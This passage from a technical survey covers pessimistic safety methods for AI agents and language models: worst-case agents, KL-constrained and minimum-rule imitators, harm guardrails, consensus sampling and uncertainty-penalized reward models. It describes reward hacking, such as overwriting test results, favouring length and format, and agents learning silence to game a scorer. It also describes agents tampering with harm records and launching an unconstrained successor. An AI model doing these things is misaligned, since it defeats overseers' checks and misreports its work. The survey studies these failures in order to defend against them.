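which is −1 or less if L + 1 is at least 2/p. For p = 2⁻¹⁰, an L of 2,047 is enough. Ebtekar and Cohen use a prior over all programs, which guarantees that p is not too small if a short program can recognize E. If K(E) is the length of the shortest such program and

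L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a constant C that doesn't depend on E, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has. This holds with certainty, and the bound doesn't involve w(μ). The proof doesn't even assume that the true environment is among the models, although the performance results do. A larger L can also keep the agent from causing E after a mentor has done so several times, whereas a single precedent can end the 2020 agent's restraint.

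Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps, out of the first T, on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3), so the share of such steps approaches zero as T grows. The safety rule triggers at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)) times on average. With L = 2,047, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.5, that limit is about 142,000 steps. Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L required, and so roughly doubles the limit.

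This agent isn't computable either, and it can't tell good novelty from bad. It won't achieve even a good outcome if no mentor can achieve it and a short program can recognize it. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might create a successor that lacks its pessimism and that a mentor might be unable to stop. Launching that successor would be an unprecedented event, but the agent would avoid it only if a short enough program could distinguish it from launching ordinary software.

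### Attempts at a version that runs

*how teams went about their research at ai safety camp* describes a practical substitute that one team developed with Cohen at AI Safety Camp, a program in which volunteers try research projects. The team kept a distribution over each Q-value instead of a list of world-models, and had the agent choose actions by a quantile below the median. They tested it in a small grid world surrounded by cliffs, where stepping off the edge meant zero reward forever. The agent's mentor moved at random but safely. The agent stopped asking the mentor for help, did better than it, and never fell off. However, the designers already knew about the danger, and the world was small enough for the agent to learn thoroughly.

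Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), identifies a need for efficient estimates of uncertainty. It develops a statistical method whose running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, rather than with the cube of that amount.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes replacing the list of models with an adversary that learns a single world-model. This model must predict the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model, but otherwise gives the agent as little reward as possible. The agent then trains inside it, where it can be punished for trying a bypass without doing any harm. For example, if lies are always punished in the training data, the adversary can choose a model that also punishes lies no person would detect. It will do so only if its training finds that model, whereas Cohen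 and Hutter can rely in their proof on the twin being on the list.

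## Acting only as a trusted demonstrator plausibly would

The agents described so far are pessimistic about the outcomes of their actions. A designer can instead keep an agent close to the behavior of people who would not circumvent a restriction, however much reward the agent expects from circumventing it. The usual method, common in training language models by reinforcement learning, is a KL penalty, which penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy. Nobody can write down a person's policy, so the reference is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that using an imitator in place of the people's actual policy can remove the protection when the agent meets something new. They propose an imitator that is pessimistic about what the people would do.

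### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The penalty uses the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as multiplier preferences, but here KL(π‖ρ) compares an agent's policy π with a reference policy ρ, over single actions or whole sequences of them. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and it is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes. Some other measures stay finite in that case. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If that distance were limited to 0.01, an agent could have a 1% chance of running the script that overwrites the test results, even if the reference policy never ran it.

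Suppose a programmer supplied the recorded behavior and would never run the script. The records are finite and don't rule the script out, so an imitator gives it a probability of 1%. This is a good imitator by the usual standard, because the divergence from the programmer to the imitator is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the programmer is infinite because it runs the script one time in a hundred. An agent that always runs the script has a divergence from the imitator of only ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. If the programmer were the reference instead, any finite limit on divergence would prevent the agent from running the script.

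Training an imitator makes the divergence from the person to the imitator small, but that does not guarantee the small divergence from the agent to the person that the designers need.

### Little constraint in novel situations

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator, which averages the predictions of every program that could describe the demonstrator (the person it imitates). It weights the programs by how well they have predicted so far, starting from a prior that halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any value below the highest the agent could expect. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy is worth more than v and has a divergence from the imitator, measured in bits over the rest of the agent's planned lifetime, of less than

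K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K again stands for the length of the shortest program. U is the agent's utility function, which could simply add up rewards, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers a small amount of code for searching through policies. The term K(vξ) is harder to picture, but adjusting v can make vξ a simple number, at the expense of some reward.

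The proof uses twins, much like the safety proof for the 2020 worst-case agent. Each program that describes the demonstrator has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the demonstrator will follow a near-optimal policy for U. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. That ratio can't change before E, because the two programs make the same predictions until then. After E, the twins together have at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's belief, and they all predict the near-optimal policy. The imitator must give any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

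A twin that predicts ruin protects the worst-case agent, because that agent relies on its worst model. The imitator averages its models instead, and an optimizer can amplify what the twins contribute to that average.

If Δ is 30 bits, the twins may make up only a billionth of the imitator's belief, but following them adds at most 20.8 nats to the KL divergence. The agent incurs this increase only once, so it averages 0.02 nats per action over 1,000 later actions and 0.002 over 10,000. If the switch earns an extra 0.10 per step, the KL penalty's coefficient τ has to exceed about 4.8 to deter the agent over 1,000 steps and about 48 to deter it over 10,000.

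More demonstrations do not change the formula. They make the simplest unprecedented event harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The arrival of step one trillion, for example, is an unprecedented event that takes only a few characters to describe. Until then, the agent can copy the imitator without using any of its budget.

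The theorem shows that a high-reward policy with a small penalty exists, but not whether training would find it. Such a policy is a safety problem only if near-maximal reward is bad, as when the agent can get it only by taking control of its own reward. No real network is an ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless regard the ideal as a formal version of very careful, open-minded reasoning, and therefore as a warning about imitators that come closer to it.

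### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To look for the effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, without further training, played the student and served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

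The experimenters first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so kept it from learning anything. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to get much reward.

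An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Empty turns are also short, so more of them fit into a conversation. The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. They used much of their budget in the first few turns, and after that staying silent used almost none, because Mixtral itself predicted that the pattern would continue. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small to change the spacing or force every reply to be empty, but they used almost all of it trying to establish the same pattern and partly succeeded.

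GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The first percentage in each cell is the share of comparisons won by the agent named first.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

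More optimization made the teacher worse and simpler. The gaps far exceed the margins of error, which are at most 5.1 percentage points.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student making remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. Their claim is a guess about the training data.

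They also retrained agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budget. The lower budget per token did not make the agents behave more like Mixtral. The share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, so the total budget is the more important one to monitor.

The experiment supports the claims that an imitator is reluctant to rule out simple behavior and that an optimizer can exploit this, but it leaves one step of the theory untested. In the theorem, the near-optimal policy has a short description because "search for whatever earns the most reward" is a short program, however elaborate the resulting behavior. Silence, the behavior seen in the experiment, is simple whether or not it earns reward, so the experiment does not show an agent getting around the constraint with complicated behavior that has a short description.

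### The minimum instead of the average

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator without this weakness, inspired by Cohen and Hutter's worst-case agent. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a small threshold η times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help with the leftover probability.

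Take two models of the programmer, A with a weight of 0.9 and B with 0.1. With η = 0.05, the imitator keeps both.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the permitted fix | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Write another test | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Run the overwriting script | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.20 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator runs the script 2% of the time, while the pessimistic one never runs it and asks for help 20% of the time. It learns from the answers which model is right. Each time the programmer makes the fix, the odds in favor of A rise by a factor of 9/7. After three fixes in a row, the imitator drops B from consideration and stops asking.

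Three answers are too few to safely rule out B, because B might be the true model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − η/w, where w is its prior weight. For B, this lower bound is only 50%. Raising it to 99% requires η = 0.001, and the imitator then drops B only after 19 fixes in a row.

This imitator can also serve as the reference policy for an agent that maximizes reward. Write ν for the minimum rule and π_d for the demonstrator's true policy. If π_d is among the models the imitator keeps, then ν(a) ≤ π_d(a) for every action, since a minimum can't exceed any of its members. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

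KL(π‖ν) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/ν(a)) ≥ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_d(a)) = KL(π‖π_d)

Any agent that stays within a given budget of the minimum rule therefore stays within the same budget of the demonstrator. Always running the script is 3.9 nats from the average in the table, but infinitely far from the minimum. The twins also lose their effect, because adding a model can raise an average but never a minimum.

The rule can be stricter than the person it imitates. If B is right, the programmer runs the script a fifth of the time, so always running it should use 1.6 nats of the KL budget rather than be forbidden. The inequality also doesn't make a KL budget any safer than it would be with the real demonstrator as the reference. A budget of ten nats would still let an agent always do something the demonstrator does once in 22,000 tries, so the guarantee is strongest for actions the demonstrator never takes.

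Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In a strange enough situation, the models may disagree about everything, leaving every action with a probability of zero. The agent must then be free to refuse to act or, preferably, to ask someone. They accept that ruling out radically inhuman behavior could limit what a very capable agent achieves.

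### How often it asks

Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step and |A| the number of available actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| η⁻³ (24/w + 12)

with the sum running over the imitator's whole life. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink toward zero. The number of requests can still grow without limit. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

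The bound is very loose. With two actions, w = 0.5 and η = 0.005, it is about a billion, which allows an average of up to a trillion steps on which the imitator has at least a 10% chance of asking for help. The imitator asked far less often than the bound allows in the paper's toy example, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with η set to 10⁻¹⁴, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

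A further theorem limits the probability of events instead of single actions. It applies to events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, and limits their probability with the imitator in charge, provided the true model stays in the set and an action's effects do not depend on who chose it. The limit is zero for an event that the demonstrator would never cause. The worst-case agent lacks this property, since it could bring its mentor close to an event that the mentor would rarely cause alone. For events that are merely unlikely, the limit is almost useless. With the numbers above, it guarantees less than a 1% chance over even a single step only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is around 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ or lower.

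All this assumes that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many settings. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it.

### Judging harm by the most cautious plausible theory

The same set of models can estimate danger directly. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, one of which is correct. The committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's, whereas a majority vote can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority.

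Some theories are more plausible than others, so the proposal selects theories by the same threshold rule as the pessimistic imitator and takes the highest probability of harm among them. Suppose three theories with weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 put the chance that an action causes harm at 0.1%, 2% and 60%. The weighted average is about 1.5%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would allow the action. If the third theory is in the selected set, the cautious estimate is 60% and the guardrail blocks the action. When η is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step and for every action.

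Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested this on an agent choosing among ten actions with uncertain rewards. Any reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode, so the most attractive actions are also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with η near zero blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With η near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged over the theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The guarantee held, but in this test the cautious guardrail clearly improved on averaging only at settings that greatly reduced reward.

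The proposal also covers how an agent might circumvent the guardrail itself. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, the evidence fits both theories equally well, so a small enough η keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the records would contradict the first theory, and the guardrail could discard it. An agent might also learn to exploit loopholes in an imperfect estimate of harm, a problem that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave open.

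A later design relies less on the worst case. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system trained only to predict, with no reward for the effects of its predictions. Its guardrail withholds an answer if answering raises the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set margin compared with staying silent. The predictor approximates the average over theories, with safety margins for its errors, so the guardrail may miss a danger predicted only by an unlikely theory. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by a product of two factors, and argue that both factors are small but measure neither. They specify what a crucial data-preparation step must do but give no finished algorithm for it, and they leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to other work.

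### Versions that can run

Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to approximate the pessimistic imitator. An ensemble of networks might stand in for its set of models, but they are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis about the demonstrator.

The closest thing to a working version is consensus sampling. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, take k models that can each generate a response and compute the probability of any given response. Their algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

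(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k)

where s is the number of models that the designers assume to be safe. After R rejections it gives up and abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1, the chance of producing a response is exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule. Applied to models A and B above, the algorithm makes the fix 70% of the time, never runs the script, and abstains 20% of the time. A second round cuts abstention to 4%.

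The risk of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and nobody has to identify those models or define what is unsafe. This guarantee holds even if no model describes a demonstrator exactly, but it requires at least s of the models to be safe, and it covers one response at a time.

In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three image sources secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never leaked it, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two honest sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the dishonest one gave all its probability to a single picture per sample. With only 30 prompts, the results are compatible with a leak rate of up to 12%.

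The main obstacle for text is getting models to agree. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because there are so many ways to write the same answer. A pessimistic imitator that writes one token at a time has a similar problem. If disagreement among its models creates a 5% chance of asking for help at each token, it will finish only 0.6% of 100-token replies without asking. Overlap is easier to achieve when there are few possible answers, as with a yes-or-no decision.

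Other recent methods replace the set of models with a direct test of whether the agent's situation is familiar. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study an imitator whose environment changes after training. The imitator has labeled demonstrations from the old environment, but only the states the same expert visited in the new one. Their algorithm uses a small set of "validator" policies to decide when to stop, and this set does not grow with the length of the task. The imitator rarely stops in the old environment and loses little in the new one before it stops.

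*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the agent's total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps. But the bound on that loss grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe an input, so it is most informative for simple problems. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore and, without a mentor, can't learn when acting would be worthwhile.

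## Marking down uncertain rewards in language models

A KL penalty limits how far a language model can move from its reference policy, but it doesn't change the reward. If the reward for an unusual answer is too high, the model still gains by giving that answer more often. Designers can instead lower the reward wherever they have reason to doubt it. Much of the reward in language model training comes from another network trained on examples.

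### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Few people could write a formula for a helpful answer, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model is a network that turns many such choices into a score for any answer. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the usual method assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

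1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In one example, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model gives only the name of a former president. Another names the current one and adds a sentence about checking the latest sources. The person prefers the longer answer. A reward model can fit this choice by learning to favor either correct answers or long ones.

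Developers then train the language model on this score, r, with a KL penalty of weight τ. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

### Why hard optimization backfires

Early in optimization, a higher score from the reward model usually means a better answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that as optimization continues, the language model produces more of the kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length and tone dominate the score.

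Small errors can have large effects because of the exponential. If the reward model scores one answer 0.5 too high, the error multiplies that answer's odds against an accurately scored one by about 2.7 at τ = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at τ = 0.05. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive an exact expression for the true reward lost this way, with the error divided by τ as an exponent.

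The same thing can happen without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, the loss compared with a good policy is at most about

C/N + ε√N

ignoring constants and logarithms. C measures how rare the good policy's answers are in the language model's ordinary output, and ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on that output. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum falls from 1.03 at 10 samples to 0.19 at 159, then climbs back to 1.00 at 10,000.

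The second term grows because a reward model with a small average error can still badly overrate a rare answer. If the language model gives some answer once in N tries, the reward model can overrate it by as much as ε√N without its average error exceeding ε. A program that draws N samples has about a 63% chance of finding that answer. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss grows in proportion to √N.

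They saw the effect with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When OASST, an open-source reward model, chose among 8,192 answers, accuracy was 5.6% lower than for a single answer. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers gives a KL divergence of at most 8 nats from the language model's ordinary behavior, less than either KL budget in the silent-teacher experiment.

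### Deriving a pessimistic reward

Designers need to measure how uncertain a reward score is before they can mark it down for uncertainty. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. One way to get p is to train an ensemble of reward models separately and treat each model's score as equally likely.

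They then value the answer as multiplier preferences would, with an adversary choosing a worse distribution Q in place of p. The pessimistic reward is

min over Q of {E_Q[r] + τ KL(Q‖p)}

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/τ)] and define Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/τ)/Z, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Writing out the divergences shows that for every Q,

E_Q[r] + τ KL(Q‖p) = τ KL(Q‖Q*) − τ log Z

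Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It can't be negative, and it is zero when Q equals Q*, so the pessimistic reward is

−τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)]

Designers had already been combining ensemble scores in three simpler ways: by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, and by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues recover all three from the formula. Expanding it for large τ gives

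mean − variance/(2τ) + (third central moment)/(6τ²) − …

As τ grows, every term after the mean approaches zero. As τ approaches zero, the worst member's score dominates the exponential average, so the result approaches that score. Keeping only the first two terms gives the variance rule with a penalty weight of λ = 1/(2τ), and this rule is exact if p is a normal distribution.

### Ten reward models and one suspect answer

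If eight members of an ensemble score an answer at 1 and two score it at −2, the mean is 0.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| τ | Pessimistic reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | −0.57 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −2.80 |
| 0.05 | −1.92 | −15.60 |

At τ = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the low score from 20% to 83%. The variance rule is slightly too lenient here because it ignores the scores' skew toward the low side. At τ = 0.25, the rule is much too harsh and gives a value below every member's score. An agent using it would prefer an answer that all ten members score at −2.5 to the suspect answer, which none of them scores below −2.

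A dull answer that every member scores at 0 ranks below the suspect answer by the mean. It ranks above the suspect answer by the exact formula when τ is below about 2.24, and by the variance rule when τ is below 2.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the finer shape of p is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five members and 47% for ten. They also set the adversary's τ equal to the τ of the KL penalty. This saves designers from tuning another number, but the derivation doesn't require it. Designers may want separate values so that an agent can move far from its reference policy and still distrust its reward.

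Uncertainty alone does not require a lower reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a mirror-image formula, τ log E_p[exp(r/τ)], by treating high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. At τ = 1 it gives the suspect answer a reward of 0.79, almost twice the mean. The case for the pessimistic version is that optimization favors answers whose rewards are overestimated.

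Both formulas depend on how well p reflects real ignorance. An ordinary reward model outputs one number with no measure of uncertainty. Its training data may also hide uncertainty, since an annotator who barely prefers one answer gives the same label as one who is certain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore discounts rewards for both the model's uncertainty and the annotators'.

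### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate uncertainty with only one, using a method they call caution. Some exploration methods give a bonus when a network predicts poorly, treating its errors as a sign of novelty. Caution turns this bonus into a penalty.

A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce what the first ten layers of the reward model compute when they process an answer. It trains only on typical answers, so it should make larger errors on unusual ones. For each of the N candidates, a program calculates

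score = r − λ × (squared prediction error)

and returns the candidate with the highest score.

Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small language model, write up to 512 answers to each question, and OASST scored the answers. They trained the predictor on Llama's answers to GSM8K's training questions, then tested it on other GSM8K questions, on the harder math problems in MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512.

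| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer samples and then lost almost eight points. The combination peaked at 82.6% and then lost 1.5 points, although the paper describes its improvement as monotonic. The paper also gives λ as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The higher value fits the results better, since in a separate comparison a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5% and 0.8 gave 81.0%.

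On the two unfamiliar datasets, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model's score. Alone, it selects the answer that the predictor rates as most ordinary. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model's score halved accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model systematically chose answers that only looked like good reasoning. In that case, pessimism helped mostly by overriding the reward model.

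Yu and colleagues' examples suggest that the penalty detects answers in the wrong format. The instructions asked for the final number after a row of hash marks. For one problem, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it lacked the hash marks. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easy problems most answers contain the right number, and that the penalty at least removes those in the wrong format. Some of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from formatting rather than better arithmetic.

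Predictors with the reward model's full architecture reproduced its computations with about half the error of simplified predictors, but they led to lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues attribute this to the stronger predictors also generalizing to unusual answers, which made those answers harder to detect. When the predictor had to reproduce a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's, final accuracy never exceeded 74.9%.

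In a simplified linear model, caution provably beats ordinary best-of-N, and its relative shortfall from the best available answer goes to zero as N grows. The proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right about the features that vary among familiar answers and wrong only about other features. A reward model that overrates length breaks this assumption, because familiar answers also vary in length.

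### Restricting the distribution instead

Huang and colleagues apply pessimism to the distribution of answers as a whole. Their method subtracts λ times the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared value of π/π_ref − 1 under the reference policy π_ref. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c)/λ)

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now grows in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially.

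Suppose the language model gives a certain answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model wrongly scores that answer at 1 and correctly scores every other answer at 0.

| Method | Chance of giving the overrated answer |
|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 0.1% |
| Best of 512 | 40% |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | 96% |
| χ² penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.1% |

More samples make best-of-N worse, and the chance reaches 99% at about 4,600 samples. With the χ² method, extra samples only bring the program closer to its target distribution, so the chance stays near 1.1%. Huang and colleagues prove that the χ² method's loss stays below a fixed limit however large N becomes. With a well-chosen λ, that limit is about ε√C, which matches the best that any method can guarantee.

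In experiments with Phi-3-Mini, the method had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, with λ tuned for each. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, where the method raised accuracy by 0.9% over a single answer, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%.

Yu and colleagues call this approach "overly conservative", and Block is an author of both papers. They object that it holds back every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Even if the one-in-a-thousand answer in the example deserved its score, the χ² method would give it only 1.1% of the time. Caution can let such an answer through if its features are familiar to the predictor, but it loses the χ² method's guarantee, which covers every pattern of errors with the same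 average size. The lack of clear gains in Huang and colleagues' tests is weak evidence for the objection, because they offer another explanation. Their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is already close to the best possible when answers are simply right or wrong.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

An ensemble can indicate uncertainty only through disagreement among its members. If all ten members score a bad answer at 1, the pessimistic reward is 1 for every τ, and the mean, the minimum and the variance rule also give 1.

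*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed that reward models can disagree in the way a pessimistic method needs. The researchers trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models, making 25 per task and model size. The 25 had nearly identical accuracy on familiar data but often disagreed on new answers, especially when they came from different copies. Their disagreement grew as a language model trained against one of them.

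Ensembles did help. When the largest reward models chose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts, a single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of five built from one copy and 90% for an ensemble built from five different copies. But the more pessimistic ways of combining scores added little. Plain averaging was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives, so most of the benefit apparently came from canceling independent errors.

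The researchers then found five bad habits that every member rewarded. An assistant trained for helpfulness began writing about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

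Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it for examples far from their training data. If longer answers were slightly better in the data, every model in the ensemble may learn to reward length, even at lengths no person would want.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the matching theory. If the members' errors are independent and average out to zero, a language model trained on the ensemble's mean approaches the model that the true reward would have produced, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. If the members share a bias, the language model approaches the one that the biased reward would have produced, and a variance penalty can't correct this. For example, if every member overrates an answer by about 3 points and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance rule at τ = 1 subtracts only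 0.125.

More varied judges may share fewer errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four language models from different developers as judges, including the model being trained. The reward was the judges' average endorsement of a solution. It rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy on GSM8K improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Because the experiment averaged the scores, it shows that the judges could be wrong together but not how much a penalty for disagreement would have helped.

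### Agents and rewards checked by programs

Developers increasingly reward models for passing an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. An agent may be able to exploit such a reward by changing the check, and Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and tampering with logs among the known methods. They note that people often assume these rewards are hard to exploit because a program applies them consistently.

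*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies reward hacking in small grid worlds, with the rules and observations converted to text. Its results suggest that the hacking comes from optimizing a proxy with a capable model, and that standard fixes for exploration and for assigning credit to actions may not be enough to remove it. If so, it becomes more important to question the reward itself.

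However, the pessimistic formula has no uncertainty to penalize if p describes only what the checker will report. When the programming agent runs the script that overwrites its test results, the checker reports a pass and the reward is 1. Ten runs of the same checker would all give that result. For the formula to help, p has to describe how much the designers would value the work, given everything the agent did to pass.

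Suppose p gives a 10% chance that a pass obtained through the script is really worth −2, and a 1% chance that a pass obtained through the permitted fix is. At τ = 1, the script's pessimistic reward is −0.07 and the fix's is 0.83, so the agent makes the fix. The 10% could come from an ensemble of models that judge the agent's whole record, if enough of them detected the overwriting. It could also come from a caution-style predictor if it made large errors on the script's commands, but those commands may look much like the ones in any other build.

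## Whether ways around a restriction look unfamiliar to the agent

Uncertainty penalties discourage an agent from getting around a restriction only while the workaround looks unfamiliar to it. How often workarounds look unfamiliar is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from studies of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Reward hacking gets around a restriction if the designers have forbidden the exploit.

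### The case that circumvention is rare

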